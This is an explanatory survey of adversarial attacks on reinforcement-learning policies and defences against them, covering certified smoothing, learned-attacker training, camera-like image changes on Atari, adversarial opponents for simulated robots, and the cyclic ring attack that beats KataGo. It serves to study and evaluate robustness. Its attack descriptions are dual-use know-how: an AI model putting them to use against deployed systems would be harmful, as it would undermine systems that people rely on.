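Certifying most of a policy's steps guarantees much less than certifying all of them. If 99% of the steps in a 1,000-step episode are certified, an attacker still has ten chances to change the policy's action. One changed action may also lead the policy to states that nobody has checked. CROP, a 2022 method, can certify single actions. It can also calculate a lower bound on the return by following every action that an attacker might cause, but the number of paths can grow exponentially with the number of steps. Two possible actions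 at each of ten steps give up to 1,024 paths.

Policy smoothing, which Kumar, Levine and Feizi proposed in 2022, gives a guarantee for the whole episode without following separate paths. It adds random normal noise with standard deviation σ to every observation. Suppose the noisy policy reaches some target return in a share p of episodes. If the attacker's changes over the whole episode have a combined L2 length of at most B, the policy still reaches the target in a share of at least

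Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ),

where Φ(z) is the area under the standard normal curve to the left of z. With p = 99%, σ = 0.2 and B = 0.2, the guaranteed share is 91%.

However, a total of 0.2 is a very small budget for Atari. A change of 1/255 to all 28,224 input values in a single observation has an L2 length of 0.66, and the guarantee for that change falls to 17%. The guarantee also applies only to the policy with noise added, which may play worse than the original.

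A certificate doesn't cover changes outside its budget, such as a tilted camera, and it doesn't show that the certified action is good. A policy that always presses the same button would qualify for every action certificate. The actions that took the CoinRun policies past the coin could, in principle, have been certified too.

### Training against a learned attacker

Keeping the action stable isn't always the best protection. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (Nakanishi, Kubo and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an agent that has to cross a valley by a short, narrow bridge or a longer, wider one. The short bridge is better in clear weather, but the wide one is safer in fog. An agent trained only to act consistently may still take the narrow bridge in fog. To learn to prefer the wide one, it has to experience what happens when its observations are wrong.

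ATLA, a 2021 method from Zhang and colleagues, provides this experience using the learned attacker described earlier. It trains the attacker against a fixed policy, then trains the policy against the fixed attacker, and repeats.

ATLA needs roughly twice as much experience as ordinary training. In the comparison by Nakanishi and colleagues, it used 10 million simulator steps on three tasks and 20 million on Ant, while proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm, used half as many. The attacker's task is also hard when observations are long, as in Ant, where it has to choose a change to 111 sensor readings. In a variant called PA-ATLA, the attacker instead chooses a harmful movement, which takes only eight numbers. One gradient step is then used to find an observation that pushes the policy towards that movement.

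It's unclear how much of ATLA's robustness comes from the learned attacker. Researchers often combine ATLA with Zhang and colleagues' regulariser, so Andam and colleagues tested the two separately on three simulated bodies. Training against a learned attacker alone gave a lower worst-case return than the regulariser in five of six comparisons. In HalfCheetah, ATLA's worst-case return was 343, compared with 3,796 for the regulariser. The exception was in Walker2d, where PA-ATLA's was 1,624 and the regulariser's was 401. But every method had only 2 million steps of training, far fewer than Nakanishi and colleagues gave ATLA, so the attackers and policies may not have finished learning.

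### Does robustness cost return?

Training against the strongest possible attacker can make a policy robust but poor at its task. *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (Li, Lv and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of training with ordinary PPO and the paper's own method, BARPO, on four simulated bodies. The table gives the average return without an attack and under the most damaging of six attacks.

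| Task | PPO, no attack | PPO, worst attack | Strongest attacker, no attack | Strongest attacker, worst attack | BARPO, no attack | BARPO, worst attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,081 | 79 | 2,101 | 1,001 | 3,684 | 1,340 |
| Walker2d | 4,662 | 336 | 2,095 | 1,270 | 4,732 | 2,699 |
| HalfCheetah | 5,048 | −213 | 1,412 | 1,079 | 4,837 | 3,181 |
| Ant | 5,381 | −3,107 | 1,709 | 1,648 | 5,024 | 2,825 |

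Training against the strongest attacker cut the return without an attack by between 32% and 72%. In Ant, the resulting policy lost less than 4% of its return under attack, but it earned only 1,709 without an attack, much less than the BARPO policy earned under its worst attack. A policy can therefore lose only a small percentage of its return under attack and still perform poorly.

Li and colleagues argue that this trade-off comes from the training process and can be avoided. They consider only attacks that change an observation without changing the best action, and in that setting the policy that is best without an attack is, in principle, also best under attack. In the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues, by contrast, the data themselves made accuracy and robustness conflict.

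But gradient-based training may not find that policy, because it raises return in small steps and can stop at a local optimum. The strongest attacker sharply lowers the return of every fragile policy, so low-return policies separate the robust ones. Training that starts at a poor robust policy can't reach a better one without first lowering its return. In a simple example, about a third of starting policies got stuck at a poor solution.

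BARPO combines ordinary training with training against a milder attacker, which changes the policy's actions as much as possible without regard to the reward. Combining ordinary training with the strongest attacker also recovered most of the normal return, but BARPO's worst-case return was 138% higher in Ant and 193% higher in HalfCheetah. The milder attacker therefore seems to account for much of the extra robustness. BARPO's worst-case return was also higher than that of the best earlier defence in each task, by 4% in Hopper, 20% in Ant, 40% in HalfCheetah and 154% in Walker2d.

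These results make the trade-off look much smaller than it once did. BARPO's normal return was higher than PPO's in two tasks and 4% to 7% lower in the others. However, it still lost between a third and two thirds of its return under the worst attack.

### Cheaper training and harder tests

Nakanishi and colleagues avoid training a separate attacker. They proved that, for a fixed policy, the attacker's estimate of future reward is the policy's own estimate with the sign reversed, so the attacker has nothing extra to learn. Their method, VALT, works out the attack from the policy's estimates. In one version, the probability of showing the false observation s̃ in state s is proportional to

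p(s̃|s) · exp(−V(s, s̃)/α),

where p(s̃|s) is its starting probability, V(s, s̃) is the policy's expected return if it acts on s̃, and α controls how strongly the attacker favours harmful observations. If two observations start out equally likely and lead to returns of 10 and 8, then with α = 1 the attacker shows the worse one about seven times as often.

VALT needed only 0.5 to 3 million steps, in large part because its underlying algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), reuses old experience. SAC needed equally few steps without a defence. In HalfCheetah, the better of two VALT versions earned 4,647 under its worst attack, while the best PPO-based defence earned 3,504 and undefended SAC earned −51. But SAC with Zhang and colleagues' regulariser did slightly better than VALT in Walker2d, and PPO with the same regulariser earned 3,196 in Ant, compared with 2,757 for VALT. VALT could also greatly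 reduce return when there was no attack. In HalfCheetah, it earned about 6,000 without an attack, while undefended SAC earned 10,985.

Andam and colleagues save computation in another way. Their method, Advis, uses the bounds on the policy's outputs to estimate how likely each recorded action would have been under attack. It then reweights the recorded returns by

(p₁′/p₁) · (p₂′/p₂) · (p₃′/p₃) · …,

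where pₜ is the probability the policy gave to its action at step t and pₜ′ is the estimated probability under attack. If each action was 50% likely normally and would be 40% likely under attack, three steps have a combined weight of 0.8³, or about 0.51. Over 1,000 steps, even a ratio of 0.99 would shrink the weight to about 0.00004. Advis therefore uses short stretches of an episode and increases the attack budget gradually. With similar batch sizes, it took about 1.4 times as long to train as ordinary PPO in HalfCheetah, compared with 1.9 times for Zhang and colleagues' regulariser and 3.9 times for PA-ATLA.

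Advis had the highest worst-case return in all three main tasks. It beat the next best method by 39% in Hopper, 33% in Walker2d and 2% in HalfCheetah, although the HalfCheetah difference is well within the reported variation. Its return without an attack in Hopper, about 2,600, was the lowest of the six defences.

The paper's tests of earlier defences may matter more than its new method. The tests used 2,328 learned attackers against each policy, whereas earlier researchers had typically used 30 to 200. The attacker settings that most damaged one defence were rarely the most damaging to another, so someone who tries only a few settings may mistake a fragile policy for a robust one. Testing six defences took about 8,300 processor-hours for each task.

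Published results vary widely for WocaR, a defence that trains an extra network to estimate worst-case returns. In HalfCheetah, at the same attack budget, Li and colleagues reported a worst-case return of 2,270, Nakanishi and colleagues 1,566, and Andam and colleagues −89. Differences between the attackers can't account for all of this variation, because Andam and colleagues also used their own implementation, a newer simulator, and WocaR without the regulariser that others add to it. Still, a single published score is weak evidence that a defence works.

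All three groups use the usual budget for each task in their main comparisons, though Andam and colleagues also report results for other budgets. All the attacks shift the policy's sensor readings, so these comparisons don't show how the policies would cope with a different kind of change, such as a worn joint or a slippery floor.

### Brightness, blur and tilted screens

Korkmaz tested Atari policies on changes that a camera or video connection might produce, such as altered brightness and contrast, blur, small rotations, shifts of one or two pixels, a slight change of perspective, and compression artefacts. Applying them requires no access to the policy's weights. In five games, these changes usually did about as much damage to ordinary policies as Carlini and Wagner's attack, and sometimes more. In JamesBond, the attack had an impact of 0.45, compared with 0.87 for a one-pixel shift, where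 1 means the worst possible score.

Many of the changed screens were also closer to the originals than the attacked screens were, by a measure of visual similarity that compares an image network's responses to two images. Lower scores mean more similar images, and in Pong a slight change of perspective scored 0.014 while the attack scored 0.613. But some changes were large by other standards. In Riverraid, Korkmaz multiplied every pixel value by 2.4 and subtracted 275, which on the usual scale of 0 to 255 turns every value below 115 black.

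Korkmaz then compared ordinary policies with SA-DDQN and RADIAL policies in two games and concluded that ordinary training produces more robust policies. The table shows the impact of each change, averaged over ten runs.

| Change | BankHeist, ordinary | BankHeist, SA-DDQN | BankHeist, RADIAL | Pong, ordinary | Pong, SA-DDQN | Pong, RADIAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness and contrast | 0.971 | 0.881 | 0.959 | 0.996 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
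| Compression artefacts | 0.984 | 0.960 | 1.000 | 0.962 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Perspective | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.996 | 0.992 | 1.000 |
| Blur | 0.983 | 0.003 | 0.985 | 1.000 | 0.805 | 0.901 |
| Rotation | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 0.990 | 1.000 | 1.000 |
| Shift | 0.989 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The table doesn't support that conclusion. Nearly every policy collapses, however it was trained. Ordinary training does better in 11 of the 24 comparisons with a defence, but never by more than 0.038. The defences do better in eight, once by a very large margin. Blur made the ordinary BankHeist policy lose almost all of its performance, while the SA-DDQN policy lost 0.3%.

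The table uses the settings from the earlier test, which had already ruined the ordinary policies, so it could hardly have shown an advantage for ordinary training. Varying the size of the change gives better evidence. When Korkmaz added between 3.1 and 20 to every pixel value, the adversarially trained policy collapsed, while the ordinary policy was barely affected. Korkmaz reports the same ranking over a wide range of settings for contrast, rotation and compression artefacts. These results leave out blur, which the defended policies handled best.

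The brightness result is credible because image classifiers behave similarly. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training made a CIFAR-10 network much worse at recognising images with severely altered contrast. Korkmaz suggests that attacks mostly add fine detail to an image, whereas brightness and perspective affect its broad structure, so training against attacks doesn't protect a policy from changes in brightness or perspective. This explanation fits SA-DDQN's resistance to blur, which removes fine detail, but it is incomplete because the RADIAL policy for BankHeist collapsed under the same blur.

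These results don't contradict the certificates, which cover changes of at most 1/255 per pixel. Even the smallest brightness change in Korkmaz's range is about three times as large. A fairer conclusion than Korkmaz's is that protection within the training budget doesn't reliably carry over to other changes, and that the defences can make some of those changes more harmful.

### Disturbed actions and rearranged kitchens

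A policy can also receive correct observations and still fail because its motors don't do exactly what it asked. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, developed a separate defence for this case. They train a second value estimate, which assumes that an attacker will add the worst permitted disturbance δ to every later action:

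Q_adv(s, a) = R(s, a) + γ · average over s′ of [ min over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of average over a′ of Q_adv(s′, a′ + δ) ].

The policy then learns from both this estimate and the ordinary one. The two can push its parameters in opposing directions, similar to the tension that Li and colleagues describe. When they do, one version of the method removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. For example, the gradients (1, 0) and (−1, 1) become (0.5, 0.5) and (0, 1).

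Wang and Liu tested more directly whether a defence works against changes it wasn't trained to resist. They trained RADIAL policies to resist changes of up to 1/255 in each input, then tested them in Overcooked kitchens with up to three extra onions or dishes. Without these additions, the RADIAL policies scored 20% to 45% less than ordinary ones. When Wang and Liu chose the most disruptive additions, the RADIAL policies did better than ordinary ones in five of six kitchens, so some of the protection carried over. But their scores were still low, between 15 and 103, compared with 202 to 304 in the normal kitchens.

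Ordinary training that started from varied kitchens beat RADIAL in all six, scoring 88 to 221 under attack. Wang and Liu's method, BAT, adds a preparatory stage because a policy can't learn from reward in a rearranged kitchen if it earns none there. The policy first learns to imitate roughly what it would have done in the normal kitchen, then trains with reinforcement learning in both normal and rearranged kitchens. Starting from ordinary policies, BAT scored 99 to 248 under attack.

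BAT also raised scores in all six normal kitchens, so training for robustness doesn't have to lower the normal return. Unlike the RADIAL policies, though, the BAT and varied-start policies had been trained on the same kind of change that Wang and Liu used in the test. They didn't test BAT on other changes, such as a moved counter or a different recipe.

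## Can an opponent exploit a policy that outplays humans?

An opponent can exploit a policy that outplays humans, even if the opponent plays badly. The clearest case is in the board game Go, where a trained attacker that lost to amateurs won 97% of its games against KataGo, a program far stronger than any human. The attacker only made legal moves, whereas the attacks on Atari policies altered what those policies observed.

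### Robots that win by lying down

Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Policies*, pointed out that an attacker usually can't edit another agent's observations. For example, a pedestrian can't add noise to a car's camera image but can choose where to stand. They therefore trained adversarial policies, opponents that learn to beat a fixed policy (the victim) using only legal actions. As with the learned attacks on observations, the victim is part of the attacker's environment, so ordinary reinforcement learning can train the attacker. The attacker is rewarded for winning and doesn't need the victim's weights.

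The victim policies controlled simulated robots in games such as sumo wrestling and penalty kicks. They had trained for at least 680 million steps by self-play, in which policies train against earlier versions of their opponents. Gleave and colleagues trained each attacker for 20 million steps. In one game, a humanoid runner has to get past a blocker to reach a finish line. A normal blocker won 47% of games, while the adversarial blocker won 86%. The adversarial blocker never stood up. It lay contorted on the ground, and the runner fell over without being touched.

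To test whether the runner was reacting to the blocker's position, Gleave and colleagues replaced the position the runner saw with a fixed, typical starting position. This made the runner worse against a normal blocker, which now won 78% of games, but the runner won 99% of games against the adversarial blocker. The adversarial blocker had therefore won only because of how the runner responded to seeing it, not by physically obstructing the runner.

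Unfamiliarity alone doesn't explain why the runner loses to a blocker lying on the ground, which it never met in training. Opponents that moved at random or went limp were also unfamiliar, yet they won less than 1% of games in the running and sumo tasks. They won up to 30% to 50% of penalty shootouts, but there a goalkeeper wins whenever the kicker fails to score. Gleave and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to the activity inside the victim's network during normal games. Under this model, activity during adversarial games was the least probable, but activity against a random opponent was only slightly more probable. Since inputs outside the training distribution aren't enough to make a policy fail, the attacker has to search for the ones that do harm, much as an attacker on an image classifier has to find the right direction in which to change the image.

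Attackers did much worse in sumo between four-legged robots than in sumo between humanoids. The victim observes 15 numbers describing the opponent's joints in the four-legged version and 24 in the humanoid version, and Gleave and colleagues took this as evidence that more inputs make a policy more vulnerable. But a four-legged robot is also harder to knock over, so the number of inputs may not explain the difference. *Observed Adversaries in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an attack on a robot with low-dimensional observations. A simulated pedestrian, who could not cross the road to reach the robot, learned to make it freeze by loitering near a corner.

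Training the runners further against the adversarial blocker cut the blocker's win rate from 87% to about 10%. Gleave and colleagues then trained new attackers against the improved runners, and these won at least as often as the first one had. The new attackers tripped the runners instead of confusing them, so the extra training may have removed the original weakness.

### Attacking KataGo

The simulated robots were less capable than people, so more skilled policies might not have the same weaknesses. Go is a good game for testing this. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a 19 by 19 grid, and each tries to control more of the board. Connected stones of one colour form a group, and a player captures an opponent's group by occupying every empty point next to it.

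KataGo has a neural network, trained by self-play, that suggests moves and estimates who will win. Before each move, KataGo uses the network to search possible continuations, and the number of "visits" measures how much it searches. Without search, it is about as strong as a top-100 European player, and with 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than the best humans.

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) assumed that KataGo doesn't learn during the attack, and that the attacker can run its network on any position but can't read its weights. Anyone who can run a copy of the program has this access.

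Wang and colleagues trained the attacker on games against KataGo, using only the attacker's own turns as training data so that it would not learn to imitate its opponent. When a normal Go program searches ahead, it predicts its opponent's replies with its own network, but the attacker used KataGo's network for those replies. An untrained attacker would lose every game against the full program, so they first trained it against an early version of KataGo. As its win rate rose, they switched to stronger versions and then let KataGo search more.

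The first attacker exploited the scoring rules. A game ends when both players pass. Under the rules that KataGo trained on, a player gets no points for an area that still contains enemy stones, even if those stones are doomed. The attacker secured one corner and left stray stones in KataGo's much larger area. KataGo passed too early, and the attacker won by passing too. This worked in 99.9% of games against KataGo without search. Wang and colleagues added a rule that forbids KataGo from passing when a pass could still change the result, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program.

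They then trained a second attacker against the patched KataGo. It won all 1,048 games when KataGo didn't search and 95.7% when KataGo used 4,096 visits. It also won 97.3% of 1,000 games against the unpatched KataGo at 4,096 visits. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 72% of 50 games at 10 million visits, which take over an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

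Amateurs who beat this attacker would have no chance against KataGo, so the three can't be ranked from strongest to weakest. Self-play ought to remove weaknesses that opponents exploit, because those weaknesses lose games. But if both players have the same blind spot, neither is likely to exploit it.

### A ring of stones

The second attacker's strategy is called the cyclic attack. The project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*, describes how the attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones around a small group of the attacker's stones, then surrounds the ring from outside. KataGo has many chances to save the ring but plays elsewhere. The attacker then fills the last empty point next to the ring and captures the whole ring, which decides the game.

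For most of the game, KataGo's network typically estimates its chance of winning at more than 99%. The estimate often drops sharply only one move before the capture, when it is too late to prevent it. A human amateur could defend easily by capturing the small group inside the ring first.

Wang and colleagues compared the network's activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a complete ring and one without. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer, but a few channels in the 26th differed strongly. Training KataGo on cyclic positions changed the same channels. This suggests where the misjudgement arises, but it doesn't show what those channels compute.

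The attack also transfers to other superhuman programs. Without further training, the attacker won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the attacker was still using KataGo's network to predict its opponents' replies. People can adapt the strategy better. Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the team, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server, without help from a computer. He even won after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would beat almost anyone. Other players have since used cyclic attacks to beat ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, FineArt and Sai.

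The cyclic attack relies on a visible shape that a person can learn to exploit, and it works on programs from different teams. The adversarial bugs in image classifiers, by contrast, are specific to one network.

### Three defences

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. The first came from KataGo's developers, who since December 2022 have started a small share of self-play games, at first 0.08%, from hand-built positions in which a cyclic attack is under way. By May 2023 the original attacker lost all 50 games against KataGo, even when KataGo used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won 47% of games against KataGo at 4,096 visits, still using a cyclic attack. Tseng and colleagues repeated this further training against KataGo networks that had trained with the defence for a year or more.

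The second defence was an arms race. In each of nine rounds, Tseng and colleagues trained KataGo with 18% of its games against the latest attacker, then trained a new attacker against the updated KataGo. Each updated KataGo beat the attacker it had trained against in more than 95% of games at 256 visits.

For the third defence, Tseng and colleagues replaced the convolutional network used in earlier Go programs with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's developer had suggested that a convolutional network might judge a group's safety by a local rule that fails on large groups. The transformer learned entirely from its own self-play games and, by the team's estimate, reached the level of top humans at 32,768 visits. The original attacker, which had never trained against a transformer, won 2.5% of games against it at 512 visits.

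All three defences failed once the attackers could train against them. The table gives the new attackers' win rates. The last column compares the total computation used to train an attacker, including the earlier attackers it started from, with that used to train the defender.

| Defender | Type of attack | Defender's visits | Attacker's win rate | Attacker's share of compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
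| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 27% | 13% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Gift | 512 | 91% | 6% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 4,096 | 75% | 9% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | 9% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, ninth attacker | 4,096 | 59% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, ninth attacker | 65,536 | 42% | 26% |
| After nine rounds | Cyclic, separate attacker | 512 | 81% | 5% |
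| Vision transformer | Cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | 467% |

The transformer's figure of 467% looks high only because the transformer had little training. Adapting the original attacker to it took about 409 days on one V100 graphics processor, compared with 563 days to train the transformer.

In the gift attack, KataGo gives away two stones for no benefit, as if it could then capture one back. A rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids the recapture, and a group of the attacker's stones that had seemed dead survives. KataGo trained on games that used this rule, and its network receives an input that marks the forbidden moves.

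The defences did make attacks harder. The gift attack became less effective when KataGo searched more, and the separate attacker in the table won only 4% of games once the defender had 4,096 visits. A commenter on *Beyond the Board*, a post about these experiments, suggested that such attacks delay the damage until it is too many moves ahead for the network to detect, which would explain why more search helps. This explanation fits the main cyclic attacks less well, since they still won about half their games at 65,536 visits.

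The arms race also made KataGo weaker in ordinary play. At 4,096 visits each, the original KataGo beat the version from the ninth round in 66% of games. The attackers took 18 times as much computation as the defenders, so running many more rounds would take a lot of computing power.

### Where Go programs stand in 2026

The cyclic weakness has shrunk, but nobody has shown that it is gone. David Wu, who created KataGo, said in Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI* (March 2026) that KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong. He still called the underlying problem "unsolved", because there are too many combinations of ring size, surrounding groups and empty points to cover with examples.

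KataGo has since adopted transformers too. AI Sensei's *Transformers are here*, a notice from a company that sells Go analysis, reports stronger play and fewer misreadings of complicated fights, but no tests against trained attackers. Given Tseng and colleagues' results, the new design alone is no reason to expect robustness. The latest network they attacked dates from May 2024, so their results don't show how often an attacker would beat the current one.

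### Missing examples or a missing concept

One explanation for the cyclic weakness is a local gap in the training data. Rings are very rare in self-play, so the network has had little chance to learn about them. The other explanation is that the network never learned what makes a group safe, and instead relies on rules of thumb that work for ordinary groups.

Wu gives an example of such a rule. An "eye" is an empty point enclosed by a group, and a group with two real eyes can't be captured. Players usually judge whether an eye is real by the four points diagonal to it. If the opponent controls two or more, the eye is normally false. But a group that loops back on itself may survive with two eyes that both look false. Beginners also miss this exception, but Wu notes that they usually understand it soon after someone explains it.

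Cyclic attacks also work against a vision transformer, so convolution isn't a necessary cause of the vulnerability. But this doesn't clearly favour either explanation, because the transformer learned from self-play, like KataGo, and rings were presumably rare in its games too. Different networks with the same gap in their data could fail in the same way.

KataGo remained vulnerable after its developers added the missing examples. The May 2024 network had trained for 1.4 years with cyclic positions included, but a new attacker beat it with a larger, more oblong ring. In the arms race, the attacks differed in the size and position of the ring and in the stones inside it. These differences seem slight to people and don't make defending harder for them, but a new variation could usually beat a program that had learned to stop the previous ones. A network that had learned to count the empty points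 around a ring of any shape should have handled them all.

This favours the second explanation, but in a weaker form, because the networks haven't completely failed to learn the concept. KataGo now evaluates most of the old problem positions correctly, so the networks do generalise to many new rings. They seem to have learned a large collection of cases without the simple rule that covers them. More examples then leave fewer and rarer exceptions, but an attacker can still find them.

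Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play contributes to the vulnerability, because always facing an equally strong opponent that reasons in the same way discourages exploration. They suggest training against a varied population of opponents, but didn't test this. They also don't rule out that a much deeper transformer would solve the problem.

### What ordinary testing can establish

KataGo had been public since 2019, and many enthusiasts and professionals had played against it or used it to analyse games. But Wang and colleagues know of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before they trained their attackers. A simple calculation shows how so much ordinary play can miss a serious fault.

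Suppose a policy plays n independent test games and never fails. If its true failure rate is p, the probability of this result is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting the probability to 5% and solving for p gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If a policy's true failure rate were above about 0.1%, it would get through 3,000 games without a failure less than 5% of the time. So after 3,000 games without a failure, we can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.1%. The games have to be independent, because replaying the same game 3,000 times tests only one game.

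The bound applies only to opponents drawn in the same way as those in the test. Suppose that a dangerous ring appears in one ordinary game in a million, and that the program loses 97% of those games. A test of 3,000 ordinary games then has a 99.7% chance of showing no losses from rings, and the bound of 0.1% is correct. But an attacker who creates a ring in every game wins 97% of the time. Testers would need about three million ordinary games to have a 95% chance of seeing even one loss from a ring.

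Testing against a known attacker has the same limit. The patched KataGo won all 1,000 games against the first attacker, which bounded that attacker's win rate at about 0.3%. The cyclic attacker then won every game against the same program playing without search.

Training a new attacker is a better test, because it searches for the games in which the policy fails. But a failed attack doesn't prove that the policy is robust, just as it doesn't for an image classifier.

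Tseng and colleagues therefore also measure robustness by the computation needed to train a successful attacker. An attacker who uses as much computation as the defender did can always train an equally strong player and win about half the games, so an attack that needs much less indicates a weakness. The attack on the May 2024 KataGo took 9% of the computation used to train KataGo. Most of that had gone into training earlier attackers, and adapting the latest of these took only about 293 processor-days, or 0.7% of KataGo's training computation. These figures are upper limits on the computation an attack needs, since someone may find a more efficient method.
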